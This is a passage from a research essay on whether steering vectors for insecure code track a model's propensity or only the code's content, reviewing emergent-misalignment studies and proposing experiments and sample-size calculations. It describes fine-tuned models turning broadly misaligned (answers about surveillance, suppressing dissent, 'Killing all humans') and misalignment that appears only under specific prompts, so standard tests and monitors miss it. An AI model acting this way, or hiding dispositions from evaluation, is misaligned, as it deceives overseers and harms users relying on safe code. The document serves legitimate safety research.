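In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for more interpretable directions by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. Then they measured how much fine-tuning raised each feature's average activation on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned behaviour. From the 1,000 most promising features, they kept the ten that steered misalignment most strongly.

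The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. The change in this one feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

They propose that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character during pretraining. A malicious character is more likely to write vulnerable code, so training on such code strengthens that character, which then also affects the model's answers on other subjects. If this is right, a high reading on the toxic persona feature would indicate a greater propensity to write insecure code, because one broad disposition produces both the reading and the propensity.

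How the features were selected limits what this shows about insecure code. All ten had to increase misaligned answers to questions mostly unrelated to programming, so a feature specific to writing vulnerable code would have been excluded, even if it fully explained why the model writes such code. The readings also average over every token outside the system message. When these tokens include the model's answer, malicious text in it could raise the readings.

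The insecure-code model had the most distinctive pattern of active features and was less misaligned overall than the models trained on bad advice. It was more likely to mention violations of privacy or a desire for control, and less likely to give incorrect answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the distinctive behaviour to the way they generated the code dataset, so we may learn little from it about code itself.

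When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions written by people for real projects, the toxic persona feature hardly rose. Programmers usually write such flaws by mistake, so this fits the idea that the feature tracks malice rather than the presence of vulnerabilities. If the training also made the model write more flaws of its own, then a model could learn careless habits without the feature rising. But the training on vulnerable code lasted only around 10 to 15 steps and may not have had that effect.

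A model can lose its broad misalignment but keep some of its habit of writing insecure code. The clearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who took a model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps, the rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. But by the end of this retraining, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. A model's score on a vector for broad misalignment could therefore return to normal while its propensity to write insecure code, which is what matters to a developer, stays high.

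Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, offers a different explanation for the connection between insecure code and general misbehaviour. He ran the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on two sets of text, one of insecure code and one of toxic chat. For each set, he extracted the main components of the differences between the two models' final-layer activations. The second component for insecure code closely resembled the first component for toxic chat. Giordani infers that training as an assistant suppresses both insecure code and toxic chat through one shared direction, which fine-tuning on insecure code then weakens.

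The overlap is suggestive, but it comes from models reading insecure code rather than from a model that tends to write it. Assistant training changes how a model processes any conversation, so harmless chat might share the component too. Comparing insecure code with recipes or travel advice would test this.

Giordani also compared the gradients (the directions in which one training step would change the model's weights) that the insecure and educational examples would produce. Although the code was identical, gradients from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. He concludes that the model learns from the intention behind the code. Some of the opposition may come from his use of mean-centred gradients. If he subtracted the average over both datasets, two groups averaging 10 and 12 would become −1 and +1, and would look opposed although both were originally positive. Betley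 and colleagues' behavioural result is better evidence that the framing matters.

### Separate, shared or only content

A vector for insecure code could represent a disposition of its own, include part of a broader disposition, or mainly represent what vulnerable code looks like. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (Dunefsky, 2025) provides some evidence for each possibility. Dunefsky used Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct and a single prompt that asked for a Python web server. He adjusted a vector step by step, rather than subtracting averages, until adding it made the model likely to continue with a particular piece of harmful code. He made four such vectors, one each for code that deletes every file on the server, leaks its password file, runs any command a visitor sends, and gives an attacker remote control.

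The vectors also changed answers to questions unrelated to code. When the model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, surveillance came up in 27 of 100 answers with the password-file vector and in none without steering. Dunefsky had to add a second vector that suppressed refusals, but that vector alone never produced such answers to this question. So a direction built from one piece of malicious code can have a broad component.

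With the remote-control vector, steering at moderate strengths mostly produced general misalignment, such as talk of suppressing dissent. At high strengths, the answers turned to hacking and often contained code. Dunefsky speculates that a weak vector can affect an unrelated question only through its general part, while a strong one overrides the question and brings in its specific content. If he is right, a researcher who tests only one strength could conclude that the vector represents either a broad disposition or narrow content, depending on the strength chosen.

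The cosines between the vectors give a rough idea of how much they share. The four harmful-code vectors had a median cosine of 0.27 with one another. Dunefsky also trained a vector on a different prompt to make the model answer "Killing all humans", and its median cosine with the four was about 0.10. Random vectors of this dimension typically have cosines around 0.01, so both values are well above chance.

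Suppose each harmful-code vector consists of one common component plus a part of its own at right angles to everything else. A cosine of 0.27 then means that the common component makes up about 27% of each vector's squared length. If the "Killing all humans" vector overlaps with the others only through the same component, that component makes up only about 3% of its squared length:

$$\left(\frac{0.095}{\sqrt{0.272}}\right)^2 \approx 0.03$$

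The common component may largely represent harmful server code, since all four vectors came from the same prompt. It probably isn't simply malice, because then a vector trained on such a malicious sentence should contain more of it. But low cosines are weak evidence here, as they were for the earlier pairs of directions.

Other informal experiments compared steering vectors that make a model misbehave broadly with ones that make it misbehave only on the subject they were trained on. The broad vectors pointed towards the direction for an evil character and towards the average shift that fine-tuning causes. The narrow vectors pointed only slightly towards the evil direction and hardly at all towards the shift. This suggests that narrow misbehaviour doesn't require much of the broad disposition. It doesn't show that a narrow vector measures a disposition, because a vector that mostly represents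 content would also have little in common with the evil direction.

The evidence favours a mixture of narrow and broad components, in proportions that depend on the examples used to build the vector. Openly malicious code seems to add a broad component of malice. Dunefsky saw no sign of emergent misalignment when he used less obviously malicious code, though he suspects that the model was too weak to recognise it as harmful. A vector built from ordinary mistakes, such as the unsafe database query, may therefore contain little malice. Such a vector would be more relevant to everyday insecure code, but models fine-tuned on insecure code would be a less suitable test of it. These models are more prone to malice as well as to writing flawed code, so a vector that tracked only malice would also pass the test.

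### Tendencies that appear only in some contexts

All these comparisons depend on the prompts researchers use for the readings. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. They then added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, but didn't ask for anything harmful. With this prompt, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the same questions 22.3% of the time.

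A simple calculation shows how an average can hide such a tendency. Suppose a vector is a perfect measure, so that its average reading in each context equals the model's rate of misaligned answers there. If 2% of the test prompts have the Python format, the overall average is at most

$$0.02 \times 22.3\% + 0.98 \times 0.4\% \approx 0.8\%$$

and a monitor would probably report a safe model. The vector has made no error. The disposition is present, like the fragility of the wrapped glass, but most of the prompts don't trigger it.

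An insecure-code vector could fail in the same way. A model might write flaws in web applications but not in sorting functions, or only when a file already follows a certain style. Its answers to neutral questions about cooking or history may then look no different from a careful model's on the vector, even if the vector measures propensity well. The prompts in Syed's study would be a poor choice for detecting such a model, since only 15 of the 115 are coding questions. Dubiński and colleagues tested general misbehaviour, not code security, so applying their results to insecure code is an inference.

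The educational data were also less harmless than they first appeared. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on them gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class and said that the request was for legitimate purposes, the rate of misaligned answers averaged 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either prompt. In GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, the rate with the educational prompt was only 0.3%, so the original conclusion largely holds there. But a low reading in a model trained on the educational data doesn't prove that the model has no broad tendency.

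Some triggers are even less predictable. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Earlier work had found that such a prompt reduces emergent misalignment on standard tests, presumably because the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour. But the trained model became misaligned when a new system prompt simply told it to be direct and honest, or to seek the truth. Trait vectors are usually extracted using contrasting instructions in the system prompt, so in a model like this one, even the instruction for good behaviour could trigger bad behaviour.

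Activations may sometimes reveal a tendency that the standard questions miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, although the model gave no misaligned answers on their test. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers at the same percentage when they asked for answers as Python strings. The two groups mixed in different harmless data, secure code in one case and conversations in the other, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the early rise in the feature may have correctly reflected a disposition that the test prompts failed to bring out.

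Further training on good behaviour can hide a tendency without removing it. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, it gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without it. This rate is low, but a developer who tested only the standard questions would have missed most of the misaligned answers. Measuring the trait vector separately for each kind of request would reduce this risk, as long as the requests include the contexts in which the model misbehaves.

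## Which experiments would separate propensity from content?

To find out what an insecure-code vector measures, researchers need cases where only propensity or only content is present. Either the text contains a flaw that the model has no tendency to write, or the model is about to write a flaw and the text contains none. The six tests below create such cases. No published study seems to have run all six on one insecure-code vector, but a few have come close to running one of the tests.

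The researcher should choose a vector, a layer and a token position before starting, because someone who can pick among 30 layers afterwards will probably find one that gives the hoped-for result. The researcher also needs to measure each model's propensity. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) provides 100 held-out coding prompts from Betley and colleagues' experiment for this, plus samples from two general programming collections. A language model judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how insecure it is. The judge's instructions allow incorrect code, so the researcher should also run unit tests.

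| Test | Comparison | If the vector measures propensity | If it measures content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review against writing | A model reviewing flawed code, and the same model about to answer a request on which it usually writes a flaw | Higher before writing | Higher during review |
| Turn swap | The same flawed function in the model's turn and in the user's turn | Higher in whichever case the model goes on to write more flaws | The same in both |
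| Security tutorial | A tutorial on SQL injection with only safe code, and a tutorial on another subject | The same, or lower if the tutorial makes the model careful | Higher for the security tutorial, if the vector includes security as a topic |
| Neutral prompts | Identical prompts given to models with different rates of flaws | Rises with the rate | The same in every model |
| New weakness classes | Requests that invite kinds of flaw absent from extraction | Predicts flaws before the model writes any code | Predicts no better than the wording of the request |
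| Steering during judgement | The model's verdicts on other people's code and its own code, with the vector added | Its own code changes | Its verdicts change |

### Reviewing a flaw and writing one

Models can often find vulnerabilities of the kind they write. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models could identify flaws in their own and other models' code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five older models reviewed vulnerable code they had written and flagged 70 of 89 vulnerabilities, with rates from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. Yet telling models to write secure code improved the results by only 4 percentage points on average.

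For the review reading, the researcher shows the model a flawed function, asks what is wrong with it, and records the activation at the last token of the prompt. The writing reading comes from the last token of an ordinary request for code. These prompts differ in much more than the presence of a flaw, since only the first contains code and asks about bugs. Two more readings remove most of that difference, one from the same review question about the fixed function and one from a similar request for code that the model usually answers safely. The researcher can then compare the effect of reviewing a flaw with the effect of being about to write one.

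The flawed and fixed functions should be about equally long, since length alone identified the vulnerable version in 91% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs. The researcher should also delete comments, because a vector could respond to their wording alone. *Security of LLM-generated Code* describes a model that labelled its own code "HIGHLY insecure" in a comment.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* ran part of this test by reading its security vector token by token. It concludes that models are often aware of vulnerabilities while writing them. In its example, the readings closest to the secure end occur in a secure password-hashing function, and those closest to the insecure end occur in a version that uses MD5, an outdated method. But a vector that only recognised flaws would give similar readings, because the flaw is present in the text of the second version. Comparing these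 readings with those from the same function pasted into a review prompt would show whether writing the code adds anything.

### The same code in another speaker's turn

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) supplies a design for the turn swap. The same text appears in an assistant, user or system message, in the model's own chat format, so that only the speaker's role changes. The study used 75 texts for fitting and another 75, in 15 families of wording, for testing. The control keeps the text in the user's turn and changes one ordinary word in a sentence before it, to measure how much a trivial edit changes the reading.

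For code, the researcher would put the same flawed function in either the model's turn or the user's turn, follow it with the same ordinary request, and take the trait vector's reading at the end of that request. The researcher would then sample many answers in each condition to measure how often the model writes flaws. If the rates are equal, the propensity and content explanations would both predict equal readings, so the test could not separate them.

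The vector may also contain a general component for who is speaking. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found a direction associated with the user's role and measured it in simulated users. The average reading fell as conversations grew longer. It was −1.69 when the prompt gave only the user's goal and −1.80 when it also described the user's writing style. The turn swap should therefore keep the number of turns and the surrounding text fixed, and include the fixed function in both positions. Suppose the readings are:

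| | Model's turn | User's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed function | 8 | 5 |
| Fixed function | 6 | 3 |

Moving the code to the model's turn adds 3 whether or not the code has a flaw, so that increase comes from the role. The flaw adds 2 in either turn, as expected if the vector measures content.

Equal readings in both turns do not rule out propensity, however, because states associated with the assistant can appear while the model reads the user's message. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) cites a model that fine-tuning taught to recognise its own text only in the assistant's turn. After later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, this recognition no longer depended on the role. Where developers have released a checkpoint from before this preference training, the researcher can repeat the swap on it.

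### A security tutorial with safe code

One experiment would compare the trait vector's readings on two tutorials of similar length. One explains SQL injection but shows only the safe query, so it discusses the vulnerability without containing vulnerable code. The other covers a different database subject, such as indexing. A higher reading on the security tutorial would suggest that the topic contributes to the vector.

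A vector that responds to flawed code but not to discussion of it could pass this test and still measure only content. To check for this, the researcher can add an unsafe query to a copy of each tutorial and compare the four texts, which separates the effect of the topic from the effect of the flaw. A tutorial may also change what the model does next, so the researcher should follow each one with ordinary coding requests and count the flaws in the code the model writes.

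In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, when the list of pitfalls prevented a flaw, it moved activations almost at right angles to the safety vector. The cosine between the shift and the vector was below 0.02 in all five weakness classes, whereas random directions among a head's 128 numbers typically have cosines of about $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$. Whether the vector measures propensity or content, the activations should have moved along it, because they were averaged over answers that had changed from vulnerable to safe.

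Two effects may have cancelled out. The list of pitfalls could have pushed the activations towards the topic of vulnerabilities while the safer code pushed them away from it. Adding the list to requests that the model already answers safely would isolate the first effect.

### Neutral prompts across models

Giving several models identical prompts that contain no flaws and no mention of security holds the content of the text fixed. *Interpreting and Steering* provides rates for two models that would make a good comparison:

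| Weakness class | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (% flawed) | Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct (% flawed) |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 28.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 27.5 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 23.5 |
| Missing certificate check | 5.9 | 19.6 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 | 35.3 |

Llama wrote more flaws than Qwen in four classes, and Qwen wrote more in the fifth, certificates. If the vector measures propensity, its readings should be higher for Llama on deserialization requests and higher for Qwen on certificate requests. A constant difference between the models' activations cannot produce this reversal. But Llama wrote 3 flawed certificate programs out of 51 and Qwen wrote 10, so the researcher would first need to confirm the reversal with more tasks.

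Two unrelated models also use different coordinates, so a vector from one has no direct meaning in the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* dealt with this by fitting a linear map between models on neutral text. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance after the transfer. A direction for insecure code might transfer less well, so experimenters should first check that the transferred vector can still separate flawed from fixed code.

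Versions of one model avoid most of this difficulty. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) works with differences in weights rather than activations. If $\tau_{\text{sec}}$ and $\tau_{\text{insec}}$ are the changes that fine-tuning on secure and insecure code makes to the original weights $W$, the paper's safer model is

$$W + \tau_{\text{sec}} - \theta\,\tau_{\text{insec}}, \qquad \theta = 1.5$$

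A researcher could instead add $\tau_{\text{insec}}$ at several strengths and check whether the models write progressively more flaws.

Experiments on fine-tuned models have a serious weakness, though, because a vector that measures only content could appear to measure propensity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on random web text. The average activation difference over the first few tokens revealed the subject of the training. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments". Adding this difference during generation produced text resembling the training data. None of these models was trained on insecure code, but a model that was might carry a constant trace of vulnerabilities on every prompt. A vector that measures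 only content would then give a higher reading in that model, and the reading would rise with the strength of $\tau_{\text{insec}}$.

A twin trained on secure code controls for only part of this shift, because it carries no trace of the flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained secure-code and insecure-code models with the same settings and tested each with two random seeds. The model trained on the educational data is a better control if it seldom writes flawed code on ordinary requests. It should then score low on a propensity vector but high on a vector that detects traces of flawed training data.

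In *Narrow Finetuning*, mixing unrelated text into the training data also removed most of the traces. It sometimes weakened what the model was supposed to learn, so the researcher would have to measure again how often the model writes flaws. The insecure model may also have become malicious. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites work that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code, so that model would be a useful subject if it did learn to write flaws.

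### Weakness classes absent from extraction

A vector extracted from SQL injection and cross-site scripting might represent only those two flaws. The researcher should therefore test it on other classes, such as hard-coded passwords and missing certificate checks.

Transfer on finished code is not enough to separate propensity from content, because recognition of vulnerabilities transfers too. Both Wiryadi and Melo and colleagues found this with code that the models only read. The transfer of recognition has limits, since scores for vulnerability classes found mostly in C and C++ were at chance in Wiryadi's preliminary runs.

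The researcher therefore has to take the vector reading before the model writes any code, for instance at the end of the slightly varied prompts in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*. All variants of a task should be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a vector may score well because it encodes the task itself. In that paper's main experiments, the model always picked its most likely next token. To measure propensity, the researcher would need to sample many answers to each variant and calculate how often they contain flaws.

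A failure to transfer would be ambiguous, because a model's tendency to write insecure code may itself be specific to a class of vulnerability. Llama and Qwen, for example, swapped ranks between deserialization and certificate checks. Measuring many models on many classes would show whether models with high rates of insecure code in one class tend to have high rates in others. If they don't, there may be no general propensity for the vector to measure.

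### Steering while the model judges code

Researchers could add the vector while a model judges other people's code, to see whether its verdicts change, and during ordinary programming, to see whether the code it writes changes. The reply-inversion task separated harmfulness from refusal in a similar way.

*Security-by-Design* comes closest to this test. In Llama 3.1, its vector strongly changed which of two programs the model chose but hardly changed how often it wrote secure programs. Taken alone, this result favours recognition over propensity. But the prompt asked the model which program it would choose, not which one was vulnerable, and the vector came from prompts in the same format. The other evidence is mixed, because subtracting the vector made four of the six models write more insecure programs.

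A cleaner version would be to ask the model whether a single function contains a vulnerability. Steering might just make "yes" more likely, so half the prompts should reverse the meaning of "yes" and "no". The model should also judge the fixed version of each function. If steering raises the share called vulnerable from 60% to 90% for flawed functions and from 30% to 60% for fixed ones, the model is calling more code vulnerable but is no better at telling flawed functions from fixed ones. This would still be a change in judgement, but it would look like better recognition if only detected flaws were counted.

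The verdict and programming tests should use tasks with intermediate rates of secure answers, because rates near 0% or 100% hide small effects. Even with the security vector added, Llama 3.1 wrote no secure answers to the code injection tasks in *Security-by-Design*, while all ten answers were secure on a task about unsafe use of Python's `eval`. The researcher should apply the same range of steering strengths when the model judges code and when it writes code. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' random and label-shuffled vectors, applied at the same layer and magnitude, would control for general disruption. If steering changes both verdicts and writing, one representation may serve both activities, or the vector may contain separate parts for each.

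### The crossed design

Content and propensity can vary in one experiment by giving a low-propensity model and a high-propensity model the same requests, with either flawed or fixed code in the context. The fixed code ensures that the comparison measures the effect of a flaw, not the effect of having code there at all. With the toy vector $(3, 1)$, and without dividing by its length, the readings are:

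| | No flaw in context | Flaw in context |
|---|---|---|
| Low-propensity model | 0 | 9 |
| High-propensity model | 1 | 10 |

The content effect is the average change from left to right, and the propensity effect is the average change from top to bottom:

$$\frac{(9-0)+(10-1)}{2} = 9, \qquad \frac{(1-0)+(10-9)}{2} = 1$$

The ratio in a real experiment also depends on how strongly the researcher varies each factor. If the context is full of flaws and the two models write insecure code at similar rates, almost any vector would look like a measure of content.

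To test the effect of propensity with content held fixed, the researcher subtracts the low-propensity model's reading from the high-propensity model's reading on each prompt, then averages the differences separately for contexts with and without a flaw. The subtraction cancels whatever the prompt contributes equally to both models. If the vector measures propensity, both averages should be above zero.

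Comparing two models can't establish that the vector measures propensity, however many prompts the researcher uses, because the models may differ for some other reason. Several models that write insecure code at different rates provide better evidence. If the vector's readings were unrelated to those rates, three models would still fall in the predicted order one time in six, but six models would do so only one time in 720. This assumes the models are independent, so six copies with the same fine-tuning would provide much less evidence.

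An interaction occurs when the effect of propensity depends on the context. Suppose the bottom-right reading is 14 instead of 10. The propensity effect is then 1 without a flaw in the context and 5 with one. Their average of 3 describes neither case, so the researcher should report the two effects separately. The interaction may occur because the high-propensity model copies existing flaws more readily.

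Flawed context can also raise the rate of flaws in both models, as it did for Sun and colleagues' coding agents. The apparent content effect would then include some propensity. The researcher should measure the rate of flaws in all four cells, and repeat the experiment with flaws that are unlikely to change that rate, such as single examples like those in *SoK* or flaws that could not occur in the requested program. If the reading rises while the rate stays the same, that is good evidence of a content effect.

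### How many tasks are enough

Before comparing readings, the researcher has to show that the models' rates really differ. Suppose one writes flawed code on 10% of tasks and the other on 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, with a two-sided test, the number of independent tasks per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.7\right]}{(0.3 - 0.1)^2} \approx 59$$

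This uses a normal approximation with separate variances for the two groups. Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. In the most favourable case, where the second model fails on every task the first one fails on, about 32 tasks would be enough.

Repeated answers to one task do not count as independent tasks. Manolov and colleagues report that 70.0% of GPT-5.1's answers were vulnerable, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. That is the error for 2,250 independent answers, but theirs came from only 150 tasks. If all the answers to a task had agreed, the standard error would have been

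$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{150}} \approx 3.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the true value probably lies somewhere in between.

The readings need a separate sample-size calculation. In the toy model, activations vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, so the readings in the crossed table have a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{10} \approx 1.6$. With the same power and significance level, detecting a propensity effect of 1 between two models in one context takes about 40 prompts per model. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 79 prompts in each of the four cells. A handful of prompts would reveal the content effect of 9, so a small pilot study could easily detect the content in a vector and miss the propensity.
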